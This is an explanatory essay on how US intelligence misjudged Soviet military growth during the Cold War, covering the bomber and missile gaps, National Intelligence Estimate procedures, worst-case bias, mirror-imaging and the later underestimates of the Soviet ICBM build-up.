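# Misperceived power shifts and intelligence errors about a rival's growth

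## How governments estimate a rival's growth

Governments decide how to treat a rising rival partly by estimating how strong it is and how fast it is growing. Some of these estimates have been badly wrong. In *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, Raymond Garthoff interprets a December 1957 judgement by US intelligence agencies, led by the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), as projecting up to 500 Soviet intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) by mid-1961, but the Soviet Union had only four that year.

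An overestimate is a judgement that a rival is, or will be, stronger than it proves to be, and an underestimate is the reverse. Either can lead a government to misread a power shift, a change over time in one state's strength relative to another's.

The CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957) estimated that the Soviet Union "could probably" have 500 missiles two or at most three years after fielding its first ten, which the agencies expected between mid-1958 and mid-1959. The 500 might therefore have arrived at any time from mid-1960 to mid-1962, and the agencies did not write that the Soviet Union would have them in 1961. They had "arbitrarily defined" 500 missiles as a substantial operational capability. But they also judged that Moscow would seek a substantial capability as rapidly as possible, so the two statements together amounted to a forecast.

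### From evidence to response

A government estimates a rival's growth and responds to it in five steps, and errors can occur at any of them. Analysts observe something about the rival, convert it to a measure that allows comparison, and project that measure forward. Leaders then believe or discount the result, and act.

Analysts in 1957 had few observations to work from. The CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* lists four launches from a new test range at Tyura Tam between August and November, two of which had put satellites into orbit. The intelligence chief of the Joint Staff thought the other two had been rehearsals for the satellites, so he disagreed even with the view that missile testing had begun.

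Analysts then had to translate those satellite launches into terms comparable with an American missile. They used the satellite weights Moscow had announced, 185 and 1,120 pounds, to estimate the thrust needed to lift them, then calculated how far the same rocket could carry a 2,000-pound warhead. The estimated range was 3,800 to 4,500 nautical miles with a single 100-ton motor in the first stage, and 5,000 to 6,000 with two such motors or one of equivalent size. Most of the agencies accepted the longer range, but the Army's intelligence chief continued to favor the shorter one.

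Analysts also have to convert a count of divisions into a number of troops. Garthoff writes that US analysts of the 1950s were probably right that the Soviet army had about 175 divisions. But they assumed that the divisions averaged 70 percent of full strength, and the true average was about half that. Their totals for the Soviet armed forces also stayed between 4 and 4.5 million men through the early and middle 1950s. Actual strength rose from under 4 million in 1948 to nearly 6 million in 1952–53, then fell to near 4 million by the late 1950s. The estimates were close to the long-run average but missed both the rise and the fall.

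Errors also compound when analysts project a rival's growth. If they overestimate its arsenal by 20 percent today and expect it to grow by 7 percent a year when the true rate is 5 percent, their estimate for ten years from now will be about 45 percent too high.

A sound estimate can still fail to reach policymakers. In the late 1980s, CIA analysts recognized that Mikhail Gorbachev was changing Soviet military policy before the joint estimates reflected it. Garthoff faults Robert Gates, then the agency's deputy director, for often not passing their work on to senior policymakers because he held a different view. Leaders may also use an estimate's figures but disregard the context. NSC 68, the 1950 paper that set out American Cold War strategy, used the CIA's figure of 200 Soviet atomic bombs by mid-1954 and made 1954 the year of greatest danger. It ignored the CIA's judgement that 200 bombs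 would not necessarily lead Soviet leaders to attack.

### Converting one economy into another's money

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the goods and services produced within a country in a year. Gross national product (GNP) is the value of what the country's nationals produce, wherever they produce it. For example, the profit that a Japanese carmaker earns at a plant in Ohio counts toward American GDP and Japanese GNP. For large economies, the two totals are usually close enough to compare.

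Each country adds up its output in its own currency, so comparing two economies requires a conversion rate. The market exchange rate is the rate at which currencies trade. If a rival produces 7 trillion crowns' worth of goods a year and a dollar buys 7 crowns, its economy is worth $1 trillion at that rate.

Purchasing power parity (PPP) is the exchange rate at which the same basket of goods costs the same in both countries. If a basket of bread, steel, rent and haircuts costs $100 in the United States and 350 crowns in the rival country, the PPP rate is 3.5 crowns to the dollar, and the rival's economy of 7 trillion crowns comes to $2 trillion. Most of the difference between the PPP and market estimates comes from things that are not traded across borders, such as haircuts and soldiers' labor. These are cheap in poorer countries, but their prices have little effect on the market exchange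 rate.

Market exchange rates are suited to estimating what a rival can buy abroad, and purchasing power parity (PPP) rates to estimating what it can buy at home. If the rival's crown falls from 7 to 8 to the dollar, its economy shrinks by an eighth at market rates even if its output is unchanged, and anyone who tracks power that way will see a shift that did not happen. PPP avoids that problem, but its results depend on which country's prices and which basket of goods the statisticians use, which economists call the index-number problem.

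### Counts, projections and intentions

Governments can correct a count of what a rival has now by gathering better evidence. Satellite photographs of launch sites, for example, can settle a dispute over how many exist. Photographs cannot settle a dispute over a projection of what the rival will have later, because the rival may not yet have decided how much to build.

Garthoff finds that from the early 1960s, US estimates of current Soviet forces were generally accurate, but projections of future forces continued to be too high, with one long exception in the 1960s when the agencies projected too few ICBMs. In 1982 the CIA's strategic analysts noticed that although the forecast for any single Soviet programme might be reasonable, all the forecasts together implied a massive and very unlikely increase in Soviet spending. Even the "low" projections were too high. The analysts could not tell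 which programmes Moscow would cut, and a 1986 proposal to explain the problem in a footnote to the annual estimate failed. Each year the agencies quietly lowered old projections that had proved too high, but they generally kept the same method for new ones.

Governments can estimate a rival's capabilities, meaning what it can do with the forces it has or could build, or its intentions, meaning what it plans to do. Richard Betts, a political scientist who commented on Garthoff's chapter, thought estimates of capabilities more useful because forces are easier to observe. He also thought the estimating process was most useful for making analysts separate what they had observed from what they had deduced and what they had assumed. Douglas MacEachin, a former head of analysis at the CIA, went further and called trying to assess Soviet intentions the biggest trap in the business, since nobody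 could know them.

Analysts probably cannot forecast a rival's forces without making some assumption about its leaders' intentions. A rival's factories limit how many missiles it could have in five years, but how many it will have depends on what its leaders want. Analysts who lack evidence of those intentions tend to rely on mirror-imaging, the assumption that a rival wants and plans what their own side would in its place. In 1954 US agencies expected the Soviet air force to have 850 refuelling tankers by 1959, because American planners would have wanted them to extend the reach of their bombers. The Soviets never acquired more than about 70.

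Intentions can change faster than forces. On 1 December 1988, US intelligence agencies wrote that they saw no convincing evidence of basic change in the Soviet approach to fighting nuclear war. Within a week, Gorbachev announced a unilateral cut of 500,000 men and the withdrawal of six tank divisions from Eastern Europe.

### The National Intelligence Estimate

Many of the American numbers come from National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs), the formal joint judgements of the US intelligence agencies. The National Intelligence Council, which now coordinates them, describes them as the agencies' most authoritative written judgements on national security. The agencies prepare Special NIEs, such as the 1957 one on Soviet ICBMs, at short notice and usually on a narrower question. Donald Steury (1996), a CIA historian, explains that "estimate" warned readers that the contents were to some degree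 speculative, and "national" meant that the agencies had agreed to them or had at least dissented knowingly.

From 1950 to 1973 the CIA's Office of National Estimates wrote the National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs). Its board of 10 to 15 senior officers, many of them former academics, assembled each draft from material contributed by other agencies, whose officers then argued over it in a series of meetings. Through most of the 1950s the figures on Soviet forces came largely from the US military services. The services had a stake in these figures because the estimates bore on which weapons they would get, and Steury notes that one fact could have large consequences for an institution's budget. An agency that still disagreed after the meetings recorded its dissent, usually in a footnote. The main text gave the view of the Director of Central Intelligence, who headed the CIA and was solely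 responsible for the estimate by law.

Specialist National Intelligence Officers replaced the old office in 1973, and the Council they belong to dates from 1979, according to *Who We Are*, published by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The Director now heads the intelligence agencies in place of the CIA's director. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates*, a 2011 guide for members of the US Congress, describes the present procedure. Once officials decide on an NIE, they circulate terms of reference, and one or more analysts write a draft. Senior officials from all the agencies coordinate the draft, which can take a long time. The agency heads and the Director then consider it before it goes to the president, senior policymakers and the congressional intelligence committees.

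A National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) covers only foreign developments and does not compare a rival's forces with American ones. Judging a power shift requires that comparison, so someone else has to assess the American side. The Congressional Research Service describes a case from late 1990, when intelligence assessments (though not an NIE) predicted that a war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait would last at least six months and cause many casualties. Several senators voted against the war largely because of that prediction. The ground fighting ended in days. A former committee staffer complained that nobody had told the senators about the American side, including the plan to use stealth aircraft.

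The Council is now much weaker. *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1* (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reports that it lost about 20 staff, including the senior officers who oversaw analysis of Russia, China and Europe. *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* (Banco and Landay, 2026) reports that the CIA stopped co-authoring the Council's assessments in 2025, though it has taken part in some again in recent months. The United States therefore has fewer joint judgements on its rivals and fewer staff to reconcile the agencies' differences.

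### Why analysts leaned towards the worst case

Analysts had to estimate what Moscow would build even when they could not tell, and for much of the Cold War they tended to choose high figures. According to Garthoff, they reasoned that underestimating the most threatening case might lead to defeat, while overestimating it would only mean buying more defence than the country needed.

Preparing for a very unlikely threat can be worthwhile if being caught unprepared would be much worse than arming needlessly. If it would be 100 times worse, arming is the better choice whenever the chance of the severe threat exceeds 1 in 101, or roughly 1 percent.

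Preparing for the most dangerous threat is a defensible rule for deciding what to buy, but it causes problems when it shapes the estimate itself. Garthoff points out that the choice between preparing for the likeliest threat and the most dangerous one belonged to policymakers, that nobody put it to them directly, and that intelligence officers sometimes made it for them by hedging upwards. A president who then adds a margin of safety doesn't know that the estimate already contains one.

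Garthoff's deeper objection is that an overestimate could enlarge the threat. The analysts treated Soviet forces as fixed, but he argues that Soviet programmes were at least partly a reaction to American ones, so weapons that Washington built in response to an inflated estimate could lead Moscow to build more. If the rival's reply increases the harm of needless arming from 1 to 10, the chance of a severe threat has to exceed about 9 percent before arming is worthwhile.

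It is much less clear how strongly the Soviet Union reacted. Garthoff describes a blind spot in the analysts' reasoning but does not measure the effect. He also writes that Washington generally did not tailor its forces to match Soviet ones, which weakens the feedback loop, since Moscow could react only to what the United States actually built. Soviet arms programmes also had their own momentum. From 1985 to 1988, procurement kept to an established five-year plan even under a reforming leader. However, the limited evidence on Soviet intelligence suggests that it exaggerated Western belligerence in much the same way, so each side may have been arming against an inflated picture of the other. Besides waste and arms racing, an overestimate may lead a state to consider preventive war, because it expects a rival to outgrow it soon and would rather fight before it becomes weaker.

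## The bomber gap and the missile gap

In the mid-1950s many American officials believed the Soviet Union would soon have far more long-range bombers than the United States. When that fear faded, they came to believe the same about ICBMs. These supposed Soviet leads became known as the bomber gap and the missile gap, but neither lead existed. In *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, the former CIA analysts Bird and Bird conclude that by 1961, and probably as early as 1959, the missile gap favored the United States.

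### Projecting 700 bombers from a few sightings

The bomber gap began at air shows. In April 1954, American air attachés in Moscow saw at least 12 and perhaps 20 Bisons, a new four-engine Soviet jet bomber, at a rehearsal for the May Day parade. According to a chapter by the journalist Fred Kaplan in the same collection, Air Force analysts reasoned that if Moscow could put that many Bisons in the air at once, it had probably built 25 to 40. In July 1955 the attachés saw ten fly past, then nine more, then another nine, and the analysts again assumed that about twice as many existed.

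The Soviet Union probably had only ten of the bombers. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, a commentary on the estimates of the 1950s, the same ten aircraft seem to have circled the reviewing stand in different formations, though Kaplan notes that nobody has confirmed this. Attachés had few other chances to look at Soviet aircraft. *Living in the Shadow* (O'Daly 2016), a study based largely on British archives, found that Britain's air attaché went back to a Moscow cinema several times to study the undercarriages in a film about the 1949 air show.

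The air shows seemed to confirm a calculation of Soviet bomber production based on the Fili aircraft plant in Moscow, which built all the Bisons. Analysts worked out the plant's floor space from German aerial photographs taken during the Second World War, and attachés reported any new annexes. The analysts then estimated the most efficient use of that space, assuming two shifts. They applied a "learning curve", American manufacturers' rule for how quickly a factory speeds up as it gains experience. They also assumed that Moscow would open a second plant once Fili reached its peak. The calculation gave about 500 intercontinental bombers by the early 1960s.

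That figure matched US targeting studies, which had concluded that the Soviet Union would need about 500 bombers to destroy the American targets that analysts assumed it wanted to hit. Kaplan argues that this assumed requirement strongly influenced the estimate, because analysts accepted evidence that fitted it and discounted the rest.

The March 1956 estimate partly supports his account. In it, the agencies described their evidence as incomplete and sometimes fragmentary, and wrote that they had therefore also relied on judgements of how Soviet leaders might assess their "future requirements". They warned that Moscow might concentrate on missiles instead of long-range bombers, as it did, but they still expected it to put substantial effort into the bombers.

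Between 1955 and 1957, US intelligence agencies projected a Soviet force of 700 to 800 heavy bombers, according to Garthoff. The Soviet Union never fielded more than 150, plus 50 set up as refueling tankers.

### Tail numbers and the U-2

By 1957 economists at the CIA had concluded that Fili was producing only about half as many Bisons as the Air Force believed. The CIA had no mandate to analyse Soviet forces at the time, but its economists estimated Soviet military spending, and their chief, Ed Proctor, used that task to obtain the data on bombers.

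The economists knew from studying other industries that Soviet factories put serial numbers on their goods. In photographs of Bisons they found tail numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. This suggested that Fili built the bombers in batches of five, rather than the ten the Air Force had assumed.

Even a small sample can be enough to settle such a question, though the Air Force objected that the CIA had too few photographs to be sure. If Fili had built in batches of ten, about half the planes would have had a last digit from 5 to 9. The chance of photographing ten different planes at random without seeing one of those digits would then have been about 1 in 1,000. Other markings indicated when the factory had made each plane, and those dates left too little time for it to have also built planes with the missing digits.

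The batch size followed from the Air Force's other assumptions about floor space, shifts and the learning curve, so if the true number was five, at least one of those assumptions was wrong. Assuming batches of ten would double the projection, and assuming a second plant, which the Soviets never opened, would roughly double it again. Together the two errors could produce a fourfold overestimate, which is close to the actual error, although the projected total also included a second heavy bomber, the propeller-driven Bear.

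The U-2, an American spy plane that flew at about 80,000 feet, made five flights over the Soviet Union between 20 June and 10 July 1956. According to the CIA's *The End of the Bomber Gap*, its photographs also disproved the Air Force's claim that Moscow had almost 100 Bison bombers.

The joint estimates took longer to change. John Eisenhower, the president's son and a White House aide, compared successive estimates in his *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*. In 1957 the agencies wrote that bomber production had fallen short of their 1956 estimate. In 1958 they wrote that Moscow had probably decided against a rapid build-up with its current heavy bombers.

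Kaplan believes that Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, did more to end the dispute than the evidence did. After the Soviet Union launched it in October 1957, the agencies could drop the bombers from their projections and still believe, as the CIA's economists did, that Moscow wanted a huge force to attack the United States. The timing fits Kaplan's argument, but the U-2 photographs and tail numbers had already undermined the bomber projections.

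Soviet leaders had a simpler reason to build few Bisons, which was that the plane could reach the United States but could not fly home, according to the memoirs of Nikita Khrushchev, who led the Soviet Union from the mid-1950s. Its designers suggested that crews bomb America and land in Mexico. American analysts had assumed that Moscow would want hundreds of the bombers, but Khrushchev considered them a waste of money.

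### From bombers to missiles

US agencies at first judged the Soviet missile programme fairly well. In estimates issued between October 1954 and March 1957, they expected the first Soviet ICBMs to enter service in 1960 or 1961. Garthoff considers this nearly right. The Soviet Union deployed its first ICBMs at about that time, although it had fewer than the ten launchers that the agencies required for an "initial operational capability".

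After the Soviet Union tested an ICBM in August 1957 and launched Sputnik in October, US intelligence agencies began to expect the first operational Soviet ICBMs sooner, in 1958 or 1959, and wrongly projected a very rapid build-up after that. The launches were good evidence that the Soviet rocket worked, but much weaker evidence of how many Moscow would build.

The rocket, which American analysts called the SS-6, was a poor weapon. Its fuel had to stay extremely cold, so crews could not store it in the missile for long, and each launch site needed a great deal of support equipment. Soviet leaders deployed a handful and waited for a second generation of ICBMs, including the SS-7, which was smaller and used fuel that crews could store.

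Analysts had no direct evidence for the figure of 500 missiles in the 1957 estimates. Kaplan argues that the Air Force replaced "bombers" with "ICBMs" and kept the number. The agencies themselves had called the number arbitrary, which fits his account but does not prove it. In 1958 the Air Force used U-2 photographs to estimate the floor space of missile factories, then applied a learning curve and assumed that more factories would follow. The same method had failed with the Bison. Even in the February 1960 estimate, the agencies based their low projection on the output of one factory and their high projection on that of two.

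The missile gap came from comparing these projections with American plans. In late 1957 the United States planned to have 24 Atlas ICBMs by 1960 and 65 by 1961. Those plans looked alarmingly small next to the projected 500 Soviet missiles.

The table compares the main projections with the number of launchers the Soviet Union had. The 1957 figure counts missiles, so it is not strictly comparable with the later figures. In their estimates of early 1960, the agencies began to concentrate on missiles on launchers, since a missile cannot be fired without one.

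| Date of estimate | Source of the figure | Projected ICBMs | Projected for | Actual launchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Joint estimate, as Garthoff reads it | up to 500 | mid-1961 | 4 |
| February 1960 | Joint estimate | 140–200 | mid-1961 | 4 |
| August 1960 | Air Force | 700 | mid-1963 | 91 |
| August 1960 | CIA | 400 | mid-1963 | 91 |
| August 1960 | Army and Navy | 200 | mid-1963 | 91 |
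| June 1961 | Joint estimate | 50–100 | mid-1961 | 4 |
| June 1961 | Joint estimate | 200–400 | mid-1964 | 209 |
| June 1961 | Army and Navy | 150–300 | mid-1964 | 209 |
| June 1961 | Air Force | 850 | mid-1964 | 209 |
| June 1961 | Air Force | 1,450 | mid-1966 | did not reach 1,450 until 1971 |

Soviet deployment levelled off at 209 launchers from 1963 to 1965 before it began to grow again. By June 1961, the forecasts for mid-1964 in the joint estimate and from the Army and Navy were therefore reasonable, but the joint estimate of current strength was still at least 12 times too high. The analysts had a fair idea of how large the force would become, but they expected Moscow to start building it much sooner than it did.

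### What the agencies made of the missing tests

The agencies' forecasts differed partly because they disagreed about Soviet aims. In the February 1960 estimate, most of them judged that Moscow probably wanted a force large enough to deter an attack and, if necessary, to strike first. The Air Force's intelligence chief, Major General James Walsh, thought it wanted decisive superiority over the United States. He therefore projected 640 launchers by mid-1963, while the main text gave 350 to 450.

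The agencies also disagreed about why the Soviet Union was testing so few missiles. It had tested only six ICBMs by August 1958, and testing slowed sharply in 1958 and 1959. The Air Force thought the slowdown meant that the Soviets had solved their technical problems and were already deploying the missile. The CIA, the Army and the Navy thought the Soviets had run into problems and needed more time. Garthoff reports that by 1961 the agencies recognized that the CIA, the Army and the Navy had been right.

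Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the Atlas, noticed the contradiction early. In his company's experience, engineers had to test a missile at least 20 times before they could rely on it. If the Soviet Union had tested only six, it could not have 100 ICBMs in service by 1959 or 1960. Lanphier concluded that the CIA was missing tests. The Director of Central Intelligence, Allen Dulles, had the claim investigated. The investigators found nothing to support it and suspected that Lanphier's sources were including tests of shorter-range missiles, which an American radar in Turkey could also track. Over the following months, Dulles and his staff reluctantly accepted that the projections were wrong.

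A panel of engineers and military officers helped to revise the estimate in light of the slow testing. In November 1958, when the Soviets had carried out ten tests, the panel expected another 20 to 30 by the following July. By late August 1959 there had been only 15 more. Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, in a CIA history that Bird and Bird include, explain that the panel therefore abandoned the idea of a crash programme and described the Soviet pace as "deliberate". But the panel still assumed that the Soviets would deploy the SS-6 in large numbers, and thought that Moscow might have 400 to 500 ICBMs by late 1962.

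In early 1960 an interagency group examined about 95 possible Soviet ICBM launch sites, including those on a list that the Air Force had at first kept from the other agencies. It confirmed only the test range at Tyura Tam, classed four others as possible and 12 as undetermined, and considered the rest doubtful or ruled them out. CIA analysts also asked American contractors what it took to deploy ICBMs, and calculated that a force of 500 would have needed up to 500,000 construction workers. They saw no sign of such an effort.

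The Air Force replied that the other agencies were failing to find the evidence. Intelligence officers at Strategic Air Command, which ran America's bomber and missile forces, claimed in briefings that the Soviets were hiding ICBMs in barn silos and medieval monasteries. Such a theory is hard to disprove, because its supporters can always attribute a failure to find missiles to good concealment.

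### How Britain did better on ICBMs

British intelligence had much the same evidence, including data from American radars that tracked Soviet missile tests, and its estimates of the Soviet ICBM programme were more accurate. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which produced the government's agreed assessments, distinguished between what Moscow could build and what it was building. In early 1958 the committee judged that Soviet industry could make as many missiles as Moscow wanted, but the committee had no evidence of production rates, locations or missile units. In 1959 it reported that Moscow had slowed the ICBM programme to give priority to space launches. It also rejected Soviet press reports of a missile with a range of 8,000 nautical miles, because its evidence did not support them.

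O'Daly attributes part of the difference to interests. The needs of the armed forces or industry do not seem to have strongly influenced British assessments, while American services and manufacturers stood to gain from a large Soviet threat. The British also had less reason to estimate the size of the Soviet ICBM force, because much shorter-range missiles could reach Britain. O'Daly finds few mentions of ICBMs in the committee's papers, and fewer predictions leave less room for an overestimate.

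The British advantage did not extend to every weapon. The British expected the Soviet Union to have 400 long-range bombers by mid-1958, fewer than the 600 that the Americans expected but still far too many. They were also less successful at assessing the medium-range missiles that threatened Britain directly.

### Why the estimates were too high

Soviet secrecy made large errors possible. Western agencies had no well-placed agents in the missile programme for most of the 1950s, and foreigners could visit very little of the country. Steury observes that policymakers tended to demand the most comprehensive analysis where the evidence was weakest. Analysts therefore had to fill the gaps with assumptions.

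Secrecy does not explain why analysts overestimated rather than underestimated. They did so partly because of the preference for worst cases that Garthoff describes, and partly because they assumed that Moscow would deploy the SS-6 widely. That assumption was reasonable but wrong. Parkinson and Potter consider it the major flaw in the February 1960 projections, but they also note that analysts based it on the strongest evidence they had, the continued testing of the missile.

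Khrushchev encouraged the error. In February 1959 he announced that the Soviet Union had organized the mass production of ICBMs. In June of that year, two of the CIA's leading missile analysts accepted the claim as fact in a paper on Soviet statements. But the agencies had adopted the figure of 500 more than a year before the announcement, and lowered their projections in the year after it. Khrushchev's boasts probably did more to delay the correction than to cause the overestimate.

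The services' budget interests help explain why the estimates differed so much. High estimates of Soviet forces helped the Air Force, while low ones helped the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money. Kaplan reports that few people at the CIA or in the Air Force took the low figures seriously, partly for this reason. They also distrusted the Navy because its intelligence chief had refused for years to believe that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb. The most accurate projections came from agencies that others had good reason to doubt. But budget interests cannot explain the whole overestimate, since the CIA had no missiles to buy and still projected more than four times the actual number of Soviet missiles for mid-1963.

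Politics drew attention to the highest estimates. Lanphier took his claims to Stuart Symington, a Democratic senator who was preparing to run for president, and Symington confronted Dulles and President Eisenhower with them in August 1958. Eisenhower had asked an aide to find out what had become of the bomber gap, and the answer made him more sceptical of the missile gap. But he could not tell Symington about the U-2, which was secret. Most Democrats in the Senate heard only the Air Force's figures.

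Experts outside government had the same problem. After 1958 the CIA stopped sending the annual estimates to contractors such as the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force. RAND's strategists then relied on the Air Force's projections. To test their conclusions against a small Soviet force, they assumed 150 or 250 missiles, unaware that some agencies expected only 50.

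The Arms Control Association, in *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, notes that when analysts give a range, others can emphasize the highest number for political reasons. The August 1960 estimate left plenty of room for this, with 36 dissenting footnotes and projections for mid-1963 that ran from 200 to 700. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap that year. Day, in *Of myths and missiles*, reports that Kennedy received a detailed intelligence briefing on it during the campaign. The briefing could not have settled the matter for him, because the agencies still disagreed. Politicians spread an overestimate they had not created, and the joint estimates were falling while the public controversy grew.

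### Satellites and the September 1961 estimate

U-2 photographs could disprove a claim about bombers at known airfields, but they could not show that the Soviet Union had no missiles elsewhere. Most of the photographs of missile sites were of the two test ranges, and Eisenhower suspended the flights for 16 months at the height of the controversy because of the diplomatic risks. On 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph suspected ICBM sites at Plesetsk and Yur'ya, and the flights over their territory ended.

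To rule out a large force, analysts had to search most of the places where it could be. Suppose photographs cover 30 percent of the possible area and launch sites are scattered at random. The chance of missing every site is about 3 percent if there are ten sites, but 49 percent if there are two. Finding nothing would count heavily against a large force but only slightly against a small one. The calculation fails if the sites are concentrated in areas nobody has photographed, and in 1960 the Air Force could still argue that they were.

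The agencies re-examined all their evidence on Soviet ICBMs for the August 1960 estimate, published in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, but still could not agree. Later that month the CIA recovered film from the first successful Corona satellite. The pictures were much less sharp than the U-2's, but the mission produced more usable coverage of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined. A second successful mission in December photographed the ICBM site at Plesetsk.

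Other evidence suggested that Moscow was waiting for better missiles. In October 1960 a second-generation ICBM exploded at Tyura Tam and killed the commander of the Soviet missile forces. Over the following months analysts worked out what had happened, and in early 1961 they detected test flights of two new missiles. In April, Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence officer spying for Britain and the United States, told his handlers that the missile gap was a hoax. He said Khrushchev had almost no ICBMs, although the Soviet Union would eventually have many.

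In their June 1961 estimate, the agencies still could not decide whether they had found so few launch sites because their coverage was too limited and Soviet security too good, or because the Soviets had deployed only a small number of missiles. Satellite photographs settled the question over the summer. Most of the suspected sites were either not ICBM sites or in the early stages of construction. In early September a panel of outside experts concluded that the Soviets had no more than 25 working launch pads.

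On 21 September 1961 the agencies issued a new estimate that the Soviet Union had 10 to 25 launchers able to fire at the United States. They did not expect the number to increase markedly in the months ahead. The actual number was four. Within days the columnist Joseph Alsop, who had helped to publicize the missile gap, reported that the estimated maximum had fallen from about 200 to under 50. The Air Force still dissented, predicting that Moscow would deploy the SS-6 as a stopgap and then build newer missiles much faster than the other agencies expected. By mid-1962 the Soviet Union had 38 launchers.

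## Rivals who grew faster than expected

The September 1961 estimate that ended the belief in a missile gap corrected an overestimate of Soviet long-range missiles but underestimated the shorter-range force. The agencies expected the Soviet Union to stop at 350 to 450 launchers for medium- and intermediate-range missiles, which could reach only Europe and Asia, but it built 709.

The agencies' forecasts for these missiles had been too low from the start. In February 1960 they judged that Moscow needed 250 launchers, would have them by mid-1961 and would then stop. In June 1961 they believed 225 were already in place but expected the total to level off at 275 to 300. In 1962 they raised the forecast to between 550 and 650. According to Garthoff, they got it right only in March 1963, when the Soviets had finished about 600 launchers and were building another 75. Until then, analysts kept assuming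 the build-up was nearly over.

From 1954 to early 1957, U.S. intelligence agencies expected the Soviet medium bomber force to level off at about 700 jets by 1958, but by 1960 it had more than twice that number. During the same years, the period of the "bomber gap", they also projected 700 to 800 heavy bombers. The two forecasts totaled about 1,500 aircraft, and the Soviet Union ended up with at least 1,600, counting tankers. The agencies were roughly right about the total, but they expected an even split between medium and heavy bombers, and at least seven in eight of the planes were medium bombers.

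### An American view of Soviet needs

Garthoff blames mirror-imaging more than missing data. American planners cared most about the intercontinental contest and called the forces aimed at Europe and Asia "peripheral". But to Soviet leaders, NATO's armies and the American nuclear bombers based near their borders were an immediate threat. In October 1963, with the launchers already built, the agencies admitted to "difficulty understanding the Soviet rationale" for them and suggested that Soviet strategic thinking was lagging.

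Garthoff sees the same habit in judgements of Soviet air defence. Analysts were puzzled that Moscow spent so much on defences that American strategic bombers could penetrate. But those defences also had to stop aircraft from Western Europe, the Mediterranean and the Far East. Some American officials wrongly concluded that one of the systems must have been designed to shoot down missiles.

Mirror-imaging can explain errors in both directions. Analysts projected too many tankers and heavy bombers, which mattered a great deal to American planners, and too few shorter-range weapons, which mattered less to them. But it is probably not the whole explanation. British intelligence also misjudged the medium-range missiles, although Britain was within their reach. Moscow also had a practical reason to build shorter-range weapons first, since its early intercontinental bomber and missile were poor.

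### The ICBM build-up of the later 1960s

The Soviet ICBM force grew from 209 launchers in 1965 to 1,371 in 1970, or about 46 percent a year. Garthoff's figures show that the agencies' projections fell short of this growth.

| Date of estimate | Projected ICBM launchers | Projected for | Actual launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1963 | 400–700 | mid-1969 | 858 |
| October 1964 | 400–700 | mid-1970 | 1,371 |
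| October 1965 | 500–800 | mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| October 1965 | 500–1,000 | mid-1975 | 1,601 |
| October 1966 | 800–1,200 | mid-1976 | 1,601 |

Even the Air Force, whose estimates had been far too high a few years earlier, expected only 600 to 900 Soviet launchers by mid-1970. The agencies' figures for the next year or two were accurate, because satellites could photograph launch sites under construction. The errors came in the later years of each projection, when the Soviets would be using sites they had not yet begun to build.

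The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72*, a history introducing the declassified estimates, notes that analysts later underestimated the Soviet ICBM force by about as many launchers as they had earlier overestimated it. The later error was proportionally smaller because the force had grown much larger. The Air Force's August 1960 projection for mid-1963 was nearly eight times the true figure, while the top of the range in the 1964 estimate was about half the true figure.

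American intelligence agencies assumed that the Soviet Union wanted what they called "a satisfactory deterrent", meaning enough missiles to survive an attack and retaliate. A few hundred in protected silos would do that. In 1964 the agencies wrote that they did not believe the Soviets would try to match the total number of American missiles and bombers, and they repeated this judgement for four years.

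Garthoff finds the analysts' mistake hard to understand. They applied an American theory of how many missiles were enough, which the United States itself had not followed. The United States also wanted mainly to deter an attack, yet it had already decided to build more than 1,000 ICBMs. The analysts would have made better forecasts by simply assuming that Moscow would copy American behaviour.

Soviet military policy also changed. Khrushchev had kept defense spending fairly stable by cutting conventional forces while he built up nuclear ones. His colleagues removed him six days after the agencies issued their 1964 estimate, and the new leaders expanded both. This change helps to excuse the forecasts of 1963 and 1964, but not later ones.

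In a February 1976 review of the record, the CIA concluded that analysts had underestimated the political and military pressure in Moscow to continue building. The Soviets had apparently set ambitious goals and pursued them with little concern that the United States might respond by building more. If so, Soviet programmes in those years were less a reaction to American ones than Garthoff's account of the arms race suggests.

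### Wohlstetter's argument

In 1974 the American nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued in two articles in *Foreign Policy* that the United States had underestimated Soviet missile deployments year after year. He disputed the popular view that American overestimates of the Soviet threat drove the arms race. He also showed that the total number of American strategic nuclear weapons had been falling.

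Paul C. Warnke, a former Pentagon official, replied to Wohlstetter in 1975 with "Apes on a Treadmill", arguing that both countries were still accumulating nuclear weapons in numbers that made no military sense. The dispute resumed in the Arms Control Association's *Readers Continue the 1974 Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate* (2019). Gregory Jones, who had prepared many of Wohlstetter's figures, wrote that Wohlstetter wanted to supply facts and did not oppose arms control. Warnke's grandson, Paul S. Warnke, replied that Wohlstetter had chosen the measure that suited him, counting Soviet missiles but ignoring American overestimates of their accuracy and of Soviet progress in putting several warheads on each one.

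Both sides were partly right. Wohlstetter's claim holds for ICBM launchers in the 1960s, but launchers were becoming a poor measure of strength. The United States added 1,060 missiles and bombers from 1963 to 1967, then stopped expanding the total and began to fit its missiles with multiple warheads. The Soviet Union added 1,050 from 1968 to 1972 and passed the American total in 1973. But in 1980 the United States still had 9,200 strategic warheads and bombs to the Soviet Union's 6,000.

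The underestimates Wohlstetter described soon gave way to overestimates. An April 1989 CIA evaluation found that the agencies overestimated the pace of Soviet modernization in every annual estimate from 1974 to 1986. In 1975 they expected the Soviets to replace more than 90 percent of their long-range missiles and bombers within ten years, but the Soviets replaced less than 60 percent. The overestimates came partly from an effort to avoid another underestimate. Analysts had used the rapid deployment of the late 1960s as their guide, but the Soviets never approached that rate again.

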